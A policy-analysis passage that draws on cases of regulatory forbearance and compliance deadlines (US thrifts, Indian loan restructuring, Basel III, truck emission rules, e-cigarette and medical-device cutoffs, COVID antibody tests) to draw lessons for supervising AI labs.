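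The relocation packages were poor, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Nine of the eleven who moved were clerical and administrative staff, which left two field supervisors for nearly 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. The examiners, who checked thrifts' books, worked for a separate office in Washington and did not leave in such numbers. But the disruption also reduced the number of examinations, which did not recover until 1986.

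The rules for federally chartered thrifts were the same in all twelve districts, so any change in the Dallas district alone would point to supervision as the cause. Kandrac and Schlusche measured the share of each thrift's assets in commercial property loans, land and construction loans, and investments in subsidiaries, all riskier than home mortgages. Before the move, this share followed the same trend in the Dallas district as elsewhere. Afterwards it rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the Dallas district, where it had started at about 7.5 percent. By the end of 1985 the difference was more than 7 points. In early 1986 ten other districts agreed to lend Dallas 250 staff for six weeks of examinations, and the extra risk-taking stopped.

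The oil and property boom in Texas does not seem to explain the extra risk taken by thrifts in the Dallas district. The effect was about as large when they were compared with thrifts in other oil states. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took on more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Commercial banks in the Dallas district had the same local economy but different supervisors, and those similar in size to the thrifts showed no increase in risk.

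The risk-taking was expensive. After adjusting for differences between thrifts and their local economies, Kandrac and Schlusche found that failures in the Dallas district cost the insurance fund about 30 percentage points more, as a share of the failed thrift's assets, than failures elsewhere. This was partly because the depleted office took longer to close insolvent thrifts. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), the published version of their paper, adds that thrifts also grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital.

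One finding particularly relevant to AI labs is that thrifts with more capital increased their risk by as much as thrifts with less. If the extra risk had come only from nearly bankrupt thrifts gambling to survive, the weakest thrifts would have increased it most. This suggests that supervision restrains firms that still have something to lose. But by the mid-1980s thrifts' capital averaged only about 3.5 percent of assets, and under 1 percent by a stricter measure, so even the stronger thrifts had little of their owners' money at stake.

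### A boom, then a bust

Hundtofte studies how forbearance affected whole state economies during the same crisis. Hundtofte measures forbearance as the share of a state's banking assets held by undercapitalised banks that regulators left open. Simply comparing lenient and strict states could mislead, because regulators may have been lenient where the economy was already struggling. Hundtofte therefore uses two instruments, factors that affected how much forbearance a state received but should not have affected its economy in any other way.

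One instrument goes back to the nineteenth century, when some states but not others began to charter savings banks. By 1980 savings banks did nearly the same business as savings and loans, but a different federal insurer, the FDIC, covered and supervised the state-chartered ones. The FDIC had over 3,500 employees and much more money relative to the size of its problem, so it could afford to close weak banks. The nineteen states with such charters tended to receive less forbearance. The other instrument is how lenient a state's supervisory district was towards its other states, since some districts were persistently slower to close failed thrifts.

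While the leniency lasted, it was linked to faster growth in house prices and to more jobs being both created and destroyed, with no clear effect on total output. Congress ended the policy in 1989. After that, a state with one standard deviation more forbearance grew about one percentage point a year more slowly, and the cumulative loss averaged more than 3 percent of real GDP. House prices in a state at the 75th percentile of forbearance rose about 2.2 percentage points a year faster than in one at the 25th during the leniency, and about 4.5 points a year slower afterwards. Incomes in counties on either side of state borders also diverged after 1989, growing more slowly on the more lenient side.

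The delay may explain why earlier research found more favorable results for forbearance. A comparison of banking crises across countries found a weak positive link between forbearance and growth, but it measured growth during the crises. Hundtofte's results agree with that finding for roughly the first five years.

Hundtofte also finds that, among banks below the 3 percent capital minimum, those closer to the minimum made more high-risk loans than those with the least capital, perhaps because they hoped to get back above it. This does not quite fit the gambling story, which predicts that the banks with the least capital would take the most risk. Banks in lenient states also held more high-risk loans than banks elsewhere with the same capital. One explanation is that careful banks had to match their reckless competitors' terms or lose business. These bank-level patterns are only correlations,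 so they are weaker evidence than the comparison of states. If competition does explain the difference between states, leniency towards some firms can also lower standards at firms that did not need it.

### India's loan relief, 2008–2015

India's central bank tried a narrower kind of forbearance. Before the global financial crisis, when a borrower missed payments, the lender had to classify the loan as substandard and set aside 10 percent of its value against losses, compared with at most 1 percent for a loan in good standing. From August 2008, the lender could restructure the loan, for instance by giving the borrower longer to pay, and still treat it as in good standing. The relief was for sound firms that were temporarily short of cash, but the central bank did not define how to recognise them, so lenders decided for themselves.

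Indian banks seem at first to have decided honestly which loans to restructure under forbearance. The Government of India's *Regulatory Forbearance*, a chapter of its economic survey for 2020–21, credits the policy with helping borrowers through the crisis and preventing contagion, and notes that economic growth recovered from 3.1 percent to 8.5 percent within two years. It also describes a study by Mannil, Nishesh and Tantri, who compared how different banks treated the same firm in the same year. Banks with many crisis-hit borrowers had the most to gain from disguising bad loans. They restructured no more than other banks from 2009 to 2011, but about 35 million rupees more for the same firm from 2012 to 2015.

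The relief was still in place by then, although the emergency had ended. Restructured loans grew from 0.74 percent of all bank loans in the 2008 financial year to 6.94 percent in 2015. The survey argues that the central bank should have ended the policy in 2011. The Indian government has a stake in this judgment, because it owned the banks that held about 70 percent of the system's assets and would have had to put in new capital once they admitted their losses. In *The Unholy Trinity*, Chari, Jain and Kulkarni (2022) describe a central bank often under government pressure to delay that admission.

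Chari and colleagues matched about 8,300 firms with their main banks, using data from 2006 to 2016. They defined "zombies" as firms with substantial debt that were borrowing at unusually low interest rates. After the relief began, lending to zombies relative to healthy firms rose by 26 to 28 percent more at government banks than at private ones. Most of this difference came from private banks, where relative lending to zombies fell by about 21 percent even though the same relief was available to them. At government banks it rose by only about 6 percent.

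The definition of a zombie is so broad that around half of the borrowers at a typical bank met it, and they cannot all have been insolvent. When Chari and colleagues also required that a firm have trouble covering its interest payments, the estimate fell to 8 percent. Still, firms with heavy debts relative to their equity also received more credit, although the policy was never meant for them. Healthy firms lost out, especially if their bank or industry had many zombies.

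In May 2013 the Reserve Bank of India's *Review of Prudential Guidelines on Restructuring of Advances* (2013) announced that the relief would end on 1 April 2015, with exceptions for delayed construction projects. It also made the relief less generous. Banks had to set aside 5 percent on newly restructured loans from June 2013, up from 2.75 percent, and to reach 5 percent on older ones by March 2016.

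The banks responded by classifying more of their troubled loans as bad, as Chari and colleagues show, but government banks did not reverse their shift towards zombie firms. In November 2014, Business Standard reported that bankers had asked for another year of forbearance, and quoted the central bank's governor, Raghuram Rajan, who called forbearance "ostrich-like behaviour". Rajan did not want to extend it and, according to The Hindu, told reporters that it had to end if people were to trust banks' accounts.

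Banks hurried to restructure as many loans as they could before the deadline. For a restructured loan of 100 rupees, a bank had to set aside 5 rupees before the deadline and 15 after it. State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, added about 119 billion rupees of restructured loans in the final three months, compared with 26 billion in the three months before. Unnikrishnan (2015), in *SBI breaks bad loan jinx, but keep a watch on restructured loans*, reports that the bank's chair admitted there had been a rush. Saha, in *Banks' Q4 preview*, cites analysts who thought that restructuring across the industry was at a record high. Cases at the main debt-restructuring forum fell from 101 to 33 that year, but only because banks were taking their cases to a newer forum.

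The rush also appears in the national figures, though it is less pronounced. The Reserve Bank of India's *Financial Institutions* (2015) records that bad and restructured loans together rose from 10.7 to 11.1 percent of all loans in the last six months of the relief, while bad loans alone rose from 4.5 to 4.6 percent. The central bank then inspected the banks' loan books. Bad loans rose from 4.3 percent of lending in 2014–15, by the government survey's count, to 11.2 percent in 2017–18.

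In the five-regime example, a firm that expects a deadline to hold invests before it arrives. The Indian deadline held, as the governor had publicly said it would, yet many banks spent the last months restructuring loans under the relief. The cases differ because a loan restructured by 31 March kept the old treatment afterwards, so for those loans the deadline worked as a cutoff exemption.

### Taking the decision away from supervisors

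After the savings and loan crisis, Congress tried to stop supervisors from waiting too long again. In 1991 it enacted *prompt corrective action*, which took effect in December 1992 and uses a bank's capital ratio to determine what its supervisor must do. A bank that falls below the minimum has to submit a plan for raising capital and limit its growth. If its capital falls to 2 percent of assets or less, the supervisor generally has to take control of it or close it within 90 days. This gives supervisors much less room to leave the problem to a successor. Thomson welcomed the rule as an important first step towards changing regulators' incentives.

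The rule is only as reliable as the capital ratio that triggers it. Under the thrift accounting of 1982 or India's loan relief, many weak banks looked sound on paper and would not have triggered it. Closing banks also takes money, and the thrifts' insurer did not have enough in 1982 to follow such a rule, even if its officials had wanted to.

A comparable rule for AI would require a regulator to restrict a model automatically once the model crossed a measured threshold. Unlike the capital ratio, tests of dangerous capabilities have no agreed definition, and labs usually run the tests themselves, so the rule would give labs a strong reason to choose tests their models will pass.

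### How far do labs resemble banks?

Unlike an insolvent thrift, the leading labs have no insured depositors, and their investors lose their own money if the company fails. An owner with a lot to lose does not want a gamble that loses money on average.

A solvent lab can still be careless about accidents that would cost more than it is worth. Suppose a lab is worth 100 and its model could cause an accident that does 1,000 of harm. A test costing 5 would cut the chance of this accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, preventing expected harm of 10, so the public would want the lab to run it. But the owners can lose no more than 100, so the test saves them only 1 on average, and they skip it. They would run it if the lab were worth more than 500.

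A thrift gambles mainly when it is close to failing, so its supervisor can watch for falling capital. But an AI lab neglects the risk of very large accidents even when it is doing well, and a regulator cannot see this in its accounts. Leniency should do less damage with ordinary product failures, which customers and courts can punish, than with catastrophes.

A lab that is running out of money and falling behind looks more like a thrift. Its owners stand to lose most of their investment anyway, and a hasty release might save the company. If the comparison holds, a regulator should worry most about leniency towards the weakest labs, at least where their models are capable enough to do serious harm.

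The banking studies offer only indirect evidence on firms whose owners have a lot at stake. In India, restructured loans reached 2.87 percent of lending at private banks and 8.49 percent at government banks in the 2015 financial year. This fits the idea that private owners are more careful because they bear the losses, although government banks also started with weaker borrowers. The Dallas study is evidence against this idea, since the better-capitalised thrifts took on as much extra risk as the weaker ones. Neither study includes a firm as far from bankruptcy as a successful lab.

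The effect of competition seems to carry over better to AI labs. Even a solvent lab is under pressure to relax its standards when its rivals test less, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race.

The Dallas study also shows that a rule has less effect when nobody checks on the firms it covers. Thrifts there moved into riskier lending under the same regulations that restrained other thrifts. This is a reason to care about staffing at any AI regulator, including the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the providers of the most general AI models. But thrift supervisors already knew that construction loans were riskier than mortgages, whereas an AI regulator with plenty of staff may still not know which practices at a lab are dangerous. Extra staff could therefore achieve less than the 250 visitors did in Dallas.

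Timing is another reason for caution. Indian officials could see when the economy had recovered, yet the relief still ran for about four years too long. Regulators would have no similar sign that a capability surge had ended, so those waiting for AI to slow down, or for technical standards to catch up, could wait indefinitely.

The harm from leniency may also take years to appear. House prices rose faster in states with more forbearance for most of the 1980s, and Indian banks reported only a modest rise in bad loans until the relief ended. A few years without a serious accident at a lightly supervised lab would therefore be weak evidence that the leniency was harmless. Some of the risk may be permanent. When the examiners reached Dallas, thrifts stopped adding risky loans but still had the old ones on their books. Labs likewise cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, though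 they can withdraw those they run on their own computers.

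## What do firms do as an announced deadline approaches?

Indian banks hurried to restructure loans before April 2015 because loans restructured by then would be exempt. E-cigarette makers and truck buyers also hurried to act before rules that exempted existing products took effect. By contrast, large international banks faced a rule that would eventually cover everything on their books, and they met it years early.

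### Banks that met Basel III early

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, made up of banking supervisors from 27 countries, agreed on tougher capital standards called Basel III. The requirements rose in steps until 1 January 2019. By then, a large international bank had to hold common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, worth 7 percent of its assets, with risky assets counting for more than safe ones. Banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide had to hold more capital.

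The Basel Committee regularly calculated how much capital the banks would lack if the final rules already applied. Its *Results of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2011* put the shortfall of the large international banks at €485.6 billion. The Committee reported that the shortfall fell by €175.9 billion in the first half of 2012. In March 2015 it reported a shortfall of €15.1 billion for the end of 2013 and €3.9 billion for June 2014. The Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2015) shows that the shortfall was zero by the end of 2014, four years before the final deadline. The average capital ratio of these banks had risen from 7.1 to 11.1 percent.

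Part of that half-year's fall reflects a nearer deadline, because European supervisors had told large banks to reach 9 percent core capital, on a looser definition, by June 2012. But the banks ended up well above the 7 percent target, and the *September 2013 Quarterly Review* (2013) from the BIS, the Basel institution that serves central banks, also credits "market pressure".

That pressure probably came mostly from lenders without deposit insurance, who lose money if a bank fails. Basel III gave them a common measure for comparing banks years before it became binding. A bank that had announced a capital ratio of 10 percent made a rival at 7 percent look weak. ABF Journal reports that the rating agency Fitch observed that some of the largest banks had set themselves targets well above 10 percent.

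Shareholders were less enthusiastic. Benjamin Cohen of the BIS (2013) studied 82 banks and found that their return on equity fell from almost 21 percent before the crisis to around 8 percent in 2010–12, and that many banks' shares traded at or below the accounting value of their assets minus debts. Shareholders also paid for much of the improvement in capital ratios, because the banks raised capital mainly by keeping more of their profits and cut dividends from almost 40 percent of income to 27 percent. The banks' equity grew by 34 percent between the end of 2009 and the end of 2012, while their risk-weighted assets grew by only 5 percent. In rich countries, about a quarter of the rise in capital ratios came from lower risk-weighted assets. A bank can lower these by making safer loans, but also by changing its calculations so that the same loans count as less risky.

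The long phase-in let banks comply out of profits. At 2014 rates, the large banks' combined original shortfall was little more than a year's profits. A bank that waited until 2018 might have had to sell new shares in a hurry, and would have gained no lasting exemption. The liquidity rule in the same package, which requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of withdrawals, was also phased in. It started at 60 percent of the full requirement in January 2015 and rose by ten percentage points a year. When it started, 85 percent of the 200 banks reporting already met the full requirement.

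AI labs would find it harder to earn credit for being early, because safety testing has no equivalent of the capital ratio.

### Measuring a rush: American trucks in 2007

Suppose dealers sell 100 trucks a month, and a rule that makes new trucks more expensive takes effect in July. They sell 130 a month for the six months before July, 70 a month for the next six months, and then 100 a month again. Buyers made 180 of their purchases earlier than they otherwise would have, and the rule had no lasting effect on how many trucks they bought. Someone who compared only the months on either side of the date would wrongly conclude that the rule had nearly halved sales.

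Economists therefore look for a spike in sales before the date and a matching slump after it. If sales spike but don't slump afterwards, that suggests demand was growing for some other reason. A slump with no earlier spike suggests that the rule put buyers off. In either case, economists need to estimate what sales would have been without the rule, using a similar market that the rule did not cover or a statistical model of what normally drives sales.

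*Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) studies the limits that the EPA set in 2001 for new heavy truck engines, to take effect in 2007. The limits cut the soot and nitrogen oxides allowed from these engines by about 90 percent or more. Trucks already on the road were exempt for life. The EPA expected the standards to add $3,230 to the price of a truck, while the industry expected surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. Some analysts openly advised haulage firms to buy early.

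The study predicts monthly sales of the heaviest trucks from 1991 to 2015 using economic growth, the oil price, the season and the year, and compares the predictions with actual sales. In the seven months before July 2007, dealers sold about 4,000 to 4,450 more trucks a month than predicted. In the seven months after, they sold about 4,700 to 5,200 fewer a month than predicted. Sales over the full period averaged about 14,400 a month, so the rush added roughly 30 percent to average monthly sales, or about 30,000 trucks in total.

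The two figures are close enough that the total number of trucks sold may not have changed. However, the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model gives each year its own average. If sales ran above that average in early 2007, they had to run below it later in the year, whatever the cause. The yearly averages also hide any extra buying spread across the whole of 2006, which is when the trade press placed the rush. Smith and Lockridge (2007) wrote in *2007 Truck Market* in March 2007 that the new rules had led many buyers to bring purchases forward into 2006, and that analysts put the total at around 55,000 trucks.

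The oil price, which rose by 66 percent in 2007, also complicates the estimate. The estimate of extra monthly sales ranges from about 2,200 to 7,400, depending on how many months are counted as part of the rush. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins could find no good comparison group to resolve the uncertainty, because Canada adopted the same standards at the same time, Mexico followed within a year, and car sales respond differently to fuel prices and economic growth than truck sales do.

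The consultancy ERM (2022) made a comparison with cars and light trucks and found little evidence of a rush before the 2004, 2007, 2010 or 2014 standards. It was working for three environmental groups, which had an interest in showing that strict standards do not disrupt the market. *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers' Scare Tactic*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the three groups, points out that four studies of the 2007 standards disagree about the size and timing of any rush, and that industry paid for two of them. But Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins also worked for an environmental group, the Environmental Defense Fund, and they found a rush. Buyers probably did rush, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

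Haulage firms did not rush to buy trucks before every new standard. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no rush as strong before the 1998, 2002 or 2010 standards as before the 2007 ones, although Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production in the United States and Canada rose by 20 to 23 percent in the six months before the 2002 date. The 2007 standards were the most expensive of the four, and they required technology that many haulage firms had never used and did not trust. An exemption may be worth little if the new rule requires only what firms already know how to do.

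Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins conclude that the rush to buy trucks early could either raise or lower pollution overall. The trucks that firms bought early were dirtier than the ones they would otherwise have bought later, and stayed on the road for years. But the extra trucks also pushed down freight rates, which made the oldest and dirtiest trucks unprofitable, so owners scrapped them sooner. The paper suggests phasing standards in, or giving credit for early compliance, so that firms have less reason to rush to beat a single date.

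### The e-cigarette cutoff of August 2016

American law requires companies to show that a new tobacco product is "appropriate for the protection of public health" before they sell it. FDA's *Deeming Tobacco Products* (2016), a rule published on 10 May, extended the law to e-cigarettes from 8 August. About 25,000 products, including cigars and pipe tobacco, came under the law at once.

To avoid forcing existing products off the market all at once, the FDA let those on sale by 8 August stay there for up to two years while their makers prepared applications, and for another year while it reviewed them. Products launched after that date needed approval first, so meeting the deadline could give a firm up to three years of sales before approval.

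Many companies used the ninety days before the cutoff to launch whatever products they could. Fortune's *Why E-Cigarette Makers Just Launched a Flood of New Products* (2016) describes firms that met the cutoff with small shipments and prototypes. Staff at the e-cigarette company Mistic worked 14-hour days to finish a device it had planned to launch sometime that year. The president of a cigar company said it had tried to do three years' work in the ninety days. Reynolds, which made the top-selling e-cigarette, launched nothing new that summer. Large tobacco companies had the money and experience to get through a review, so an exemption was worth less to them than to a small firm that might never pass review.

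The number of products the cutoff brought forward is hard to estimate. *Evolution of Electronic Cigarette Brands From 2013-2014 to 2016-2017* (Hsu, Sun and Zhu, 2018) counted 7,764 flavours on brands' websites in its first survey and 15,586 in its second. Brands in both surveys sold an average of 6.7 models in the first and 17.2 in the second. The number of brands did not seem to grow, so existing brands were widening their ranges. But the surveys are almost three years apart, and much of the growth may have come before anyone knew the date. *E-Cigs See Market Lift* (Ericksen, 2016) reports that convenience stores sold more e-cigarettes that August after a weak spring, but a shop can sell more without stocking anything new.

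The FDA then repeatedly moved the deadline for applications. In May 2017 it postponed the deadline by three months, to November 2018. In August 2017 it gave e-cigarettes until 2022 and dropped the one-year limit on how long a product could stay on sale during review. Health groups sued, and in May 2019 the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland struck down the August 2017 policy in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration*. Judge Paul Grimm wrote that the policy gave manufacturers "a holiday from meeting the obligations of the law". He held that the FDA had no power to suspend a central part of the statute for every manufacturer for five years or more. The agency had also skipped the public consultation that the law requires.

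By then, teenagers' use of e-cigarettes had risen sharply. Between 2017 and 2018, the number of high-school students who used them rose by more than 75 percent, and the number of middle-school students by nearly 50 percent. The 2016 exemption is a more plausible cause than the postponements, because under the original timetable a company that applied on time could have kept selling until August 2019 anyway. But the products that companies rushed out in the summer of 2016 were not necessarily the ones teenagers took up. Juul, the best-known brand, had been on sale since 2015.

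The postponements affected how firms prepared. When Judge Grimm of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland set a new deadline in July 2019, he found a "shockingly low rate of filings" and "a purposeful avoidance by the industry" of the review. Manufacturers replied that the FDA had not finished its rules for applications, that too few laboratories could run the tests, and that small firms could not do their own testing. The agency answered that the statute already set out the basic requirements and that the FDA had authorised more than a thousand tobacco products without the missing rules. The point about laboratories seems fair for small companies, but it does not explain why the richest ones were also slow.

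The health groups wanted a four-month deadline. Judge Grimm set a ten-month one, as the FDA had suggested, partly because former smokers might have returned to cigarettes if e-cigarettes had suddenly disappeared. The American Lung Association's *In Public Health Win, Federal Court Sets 10-Month Deadline for E-Cigarette Makers* (2019) gives the date as 12 May 2020. CStore Decisions' *Court of Appeals Upholds September PMTA Deadline* (2020) reports that the deadline moved again during the pandemic, to 9 September, and that an appeals court dismissed the challenges to Grimm's decisions.

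This time, by the FDA's count, companies submitted applications for more than 6.5 million products by the September date. One company accounted for about 4.5 million of these products, and the FDA refused to review its applications because they lacked required contents. The firm deadline led companies to apply but did not ensure that they did the research a good application needs.

A cutoff also has to keep later products out, which the FDA struggled to do. In October 2019 it wrote to Eonsmoke about nearly 100 flavoured products that had come onto the market after August 2016 without review, according to Truth Initiative's *Action Needed* (2020). Truth Initiative's *E-cigarette products sold on the market quadruple in just one year* counts 453 products in American shops in June 2021 and 2,023 a year later, many of them unauthorised. Truth Initiative campaigns against tobacco and was one of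 the groups that sued, but the count comes from retail sales data. Once firms see others selling new products without approval, they have less reason to rush products out before a cutoff or to apply for approval.

### Medical devices and the old certificates

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 replaced rules from the 1990s. Under both, a private certifier called a notified body has to check riskier devices before they go on sale. Until the new regulation applied, a manufacturer could renew a certificate under the old rules and use it until May 2024 at the latest, as long as the device did not change significantly. During the pandemic, the EU postponed the date the regulation applied by a year, to May 2021, which gave manufacturers another year to renew. A manufacturer that renewed just before that date could put off the new requirements for three years.

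In 2022 about 23,000 of the old certificates were still valid, and roughly three-quarters of them were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. This bunching could reflect a rush to renew, but the law itself would have caused much of it, because any five-year certificate issued in the last two years of the old rules expired at the same May 2024 limit.

Manufacturers were slow to move to the new system. By October 2022 notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications under the new regulation and issued about 2,000 certificates. In March 2023 the EU postponed the end of the transition again, to December 2027 for higher-risk devices and December 2028 for lower-risk ones. According to the amending law, the delay was needed because notified bodies lacked capacity and many manufacturers were not ready. Without the delay, patients might have lost access to devices that nobody considered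 unsafe, so the EU, like the car regulators of the 1970s, had little choice but to extend the deadline.

To qualify for this extension, a manufacturer had to set up a quality management system that met the new regulation and apply to a notified body by May 2024, then sign an agreement with that body by September. The FDA's 2017 extension had no such conditions, so an e-cigarette company could ignore the whole process until 2022 and keep selling.

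In late 2026, nine years after the EU adopted the new rules, manufacturers that met those conditions can still sell devices under certificates from the old ones. The Commission proposed simplifying the regulation in December 2025, which gives firms another reason to wonder which requirements will eventually apply. The conditions guarantee only that a manufacturer has started the certification process, because it can apply on time and then be slow to answer the notified body's questions.

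### Crypto firms and the July 2026 deadline

MiCA, the EU's regulation of crypto-assets, began to apply to exchanges and similar businesses on 30 December 2024. Firms already operating legally under national law could carry on without an EU licence until a regulator granted or refused them one, or until 1 July 2026 at the latest. A firm not yet in business therefore had a reason to start before the end of 2024.

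Each country could shorten the eighteen-month period. The Netherlands cut it to six months. Its regulator had been taking applications since the spring and issued the first licences on the day the rules took effect. France kept the full period, and in January 2026, with less than six months left, its markets regulator said that about 90 registered firms still had no licence. Around 30 percent of them had applied, around 40 percent did not plan to, and the rest had not answered the regulator's letter.

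The contrast suggests that a longer period led firms to put off applying, but two countries are limited evidence, and their crypto industries differ. A firm leaving the market is also not a failure of the rule. A small exchange that could never have afforded a licence might sensibly use its last months to return customers' money and close. Firms that had told the regulator nothing are the worrying ones, because their customers could not know whether to move their assets elsewhere.

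### Exemption, notice and extension

In these cases, the terms of an exemption explain firms' behaviour better than the length of notice does. Truck buyers knew about the 2007 standards for six years but still rushed to buy in the last months, because the later they bought a truck under the old rules, the longer it would serve them. E-cigarette companies had three months and launched products in that time, because a product only had to be on the market to qualify for the FDA's exemption. With more notice, they could have launched more.

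Regulators can reduce the incentive to launch before such a date by narrowing the exemption. If the FDA had exempted only products on sale before it announced the rule in May, a product launched in July would not have qualified. That would have been harsh on companies that had spent years developing a product for release that summer, but the agency could have made exceptions for them. The EU's device rules instead withdrew the exemption from any device whose design changed significantly. This stops firms from using an old certificate to sell what is effectively a new product, but it also discourages improvements, including ones that would make a device safer. The same problem could arise under the EU's AI Act, which gives general-purpose AI models already on the market extra time to comply.

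Long notice helps when the rule will reach everyone and firms can comply gradually. Banks could add to their capital each quarter and show investors the result. But a manufacturer waiting for a notified body, or an e-cigarette company without access to a laboratory, gains little time by starting early if the people who must check its work are not ready. This is a reason to use a grace period for AI rules to train evaluators and settle what tests should contain, rather than leave all the preparation to the AI labs.

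Extensions seem to do the most harm when every firm gets one regardless of what it has done. A company that had prepared an e-cigarette application for 2018 gained nothing over a rival that had not, much as Ford stood to lose its investment in cleaner cars. The EU's 2023 conditions did separate firms that had begun the work from those that had not, but they came only after manufacturers had seen two dates postponed. A regulator that expects to need an extension could announce at the outset that only firms already doing the work would get more time.

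## Do companies keep safety promises made in exchange for early access to the market?

Regulators of drugs and medical tests sometimes let a company sell a product before anyone has good evidence that it works, on condition that the company supplies the evidence later. Companies tend to supply it promptly when they expect it to help them. Otherwise they are often late, and a few never run the study. The closest parallel to leniency towards AI labs is COVID-19 antibody testing, because the FDA relaxed its rules when new products were arriving faster than it could review them.

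### Antibody tests in the spring of 2020

Antibody tests look for signs of past infection in the blood and cannot diagnose a current one. In an emergency, a company normally needs an emergency use authorisation to sell a new test, and the FDA reviews its data faster than for ordinary approval. On 16 March 2020 the FDA announced that it would not object if companies sold COVID-19 antibody tests without this authorisation. Companies had to check their tests' accuracy, notify the FDA and include certain information with the tests, such as a notice that the agency had not reviewed them. They did not have to apply for authorisation, even later.

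According to the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG, 2022), the FDA wanted to save its reviewers for diagnostic tests, which detect current infections. The FDA thought antibody tests would mainly help scientists study immunity, and it limited their use to qualified laboratories. But in a letter, 113 members of Congress called for rapid deployment of antibody tests so that people could prove they were immune (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021, *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*). Nobody yet knew how well antibodies protected people from a second infection, or for how long.

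Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told the FDA that they would sell antibody tests, and by the end of April 164 had. Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the FDA officials responsible for devices and diagnostics, gave these figures in a 2021 *New England Journal of Medicine* article that Fierce Biotech quotes at length. Some sellers also marketed scar lotion or "male enhancement powder", according to West and colleagues, and some falsely claimed FDA approval. The FDA listed the tests on its website, which made unreviewed products look official.

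Many of the tests were poor. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests with an advertised specificity of 97 percent, meaning that 97 of every 100 people without antibodies would correctly test negative. The real figure was close to 20. The FDA asked the National Cancer Institute to evaluate manufacturers' tests, and by early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications for the evaluated tests lacked adequate performance data. Those tests may not be typical, since they included some the FDA already wanted more information about. But *Comprehensive, Comparative Evaluation of 35 Manual SARS-CoV-2 Serological Assays* also found that quality varied widely, with specificity ranging from 56 to 100 percent and sensitivity, the share of people with antibodies who correctly test positive, ranging from about 60 to 100 percent.

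Low specificity does the most damage when few people have had the disease. Suppose 50 people in a town of 1,000 have been infected. A test with 56 percent specificity would give about 418 of the other 950 people a false positive, so roughly nine in ten positive results would be false. Some people with false positives might stop taking precautions because they think they are immune.

On 4 May the FDA changed the policy to require manufacturers to apply for authorisation within ten business days, including for tests already on sale. It also set minimum accuracy levels, including 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. These levels were not extreme, since a test that only just met them would still give about 48 false positives and 45 true ones in the town of 1,000. When the FDA announced the change, only 12 of the tests on the market had been reviewed.

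By July 2021 the FDA had removed 268 commercial antibody tests from its list because their makers had either not applied or not fixed serious problems in time, according to *FDA Oversight of COVID-19 Tests*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. That is more than the total on sale at the end of April 2020, because companies could still start selling tests before the FDA had reviewed their applications. One test stayed on the list for 359 days before the agency refused it. The FDA also stopped shipments at the border and sent warning letters to sellers, but West and colleagues found no recalls of tests that customers had already bought.

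Shuren and Stenzel called the March policy "flawed" and wrote that, in hindsight, they would not have allowed the tests onto the market without review. MedTech Dive reports that they also blamed government officials who had promoted antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy.

### Why diagnostic tests went better

The FDA was also lenient about diagnostic tests, but developers had to apply for authorisation within 15 business days. From 29 February, qualified laboratories could use their own tests once they had checked them and notified the agency. Manufacturers could sell theirs on similar terms from 16 March.

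Requiring laboratories to apply did not guarantee good tests. When the FDA examined the first 125 applications from laboratories, it found problems with the design or checking of 82 tests. But because it had the applications, the agency could see the problems, and it worked with the laboratories to correct them and turned down several tests. Without applications, it would have had to wait for complaints or buy the tests and examine them itself, as it eventually did for antibody tests.

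Most manufacturers of diagnostic tests did not use the leniency and waited for authorisation before selling anything. HHS OIG could not establish why, but one developer that had started selling early told the inspectors that insurers would not pay for its test until the FDA authorised it. Authorisation also gave companies some protection from lawsuits. Outside pressure seems to have influenced these manufacturers much as it did the firm in the five-regime example. Buyers of antibody tests were less demanding. Cities bought them in bulk, and individuals paid $40 to $150 themselves.

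Strict rules also had drawbacks. For most of February 2020, the only authorised test in the country came from the CDC, the federal public health agency, and contamination during manufacturing had made it unusable in many laboratories. On 21 February the CDC told the FDA that only seven public health laboratories were using it. Industry associations told GAO that the later leniency was instrumental in expanding testing quickly, and one association wished it had come sooner.

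The FDA let its leniency on diagnostic tests continue for too long. GAO criticises the agency for never saying when, or under what conditions, the policy would end. By the autumn of 2020 the FDA had authorised nearly 300 tests, and its officials thought the risks of leaving others unreviewed had begun to outweigh the benefits. The agency did not start to phase out the policy until November 2021. The delay was partly political, because in August 2020 the health department had stopped the FDA from requiring reviews of laboratories' own tests. At the end of September 2021 the agency had authorised 412 tests and was allowing 370 others to be used without authorisation, but it did not know how many of those 370 were in use.

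An AI regulator in a capability surge would share some of the FDA's difficulties, including a shortage of reviewers and pressure from politicians eager for the product. But the leading labs are few, well known and closely watched, so like the established diagnostics manufacturers, they have more to lose than an unknown importer of antibody tests.

### Drugs approved on early evidence

In 1992 the FDA created *accelerated approval*, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on the basis of an early sign that the drug probably helps patients. For a cancer drug, this sign is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw it if the trial fails or the company never runs it.

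A company breaks no rule by selling a drug that the FDA approved early in exchange for a promised trial. The FDA practises forbearance when it lets sales continue after that trial is overdue.

Drug companies have fairly often been late with the trials they promised in exchange for early approval. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022) counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 had trials that were between five and almost twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on 18 drugs with overdue trials.

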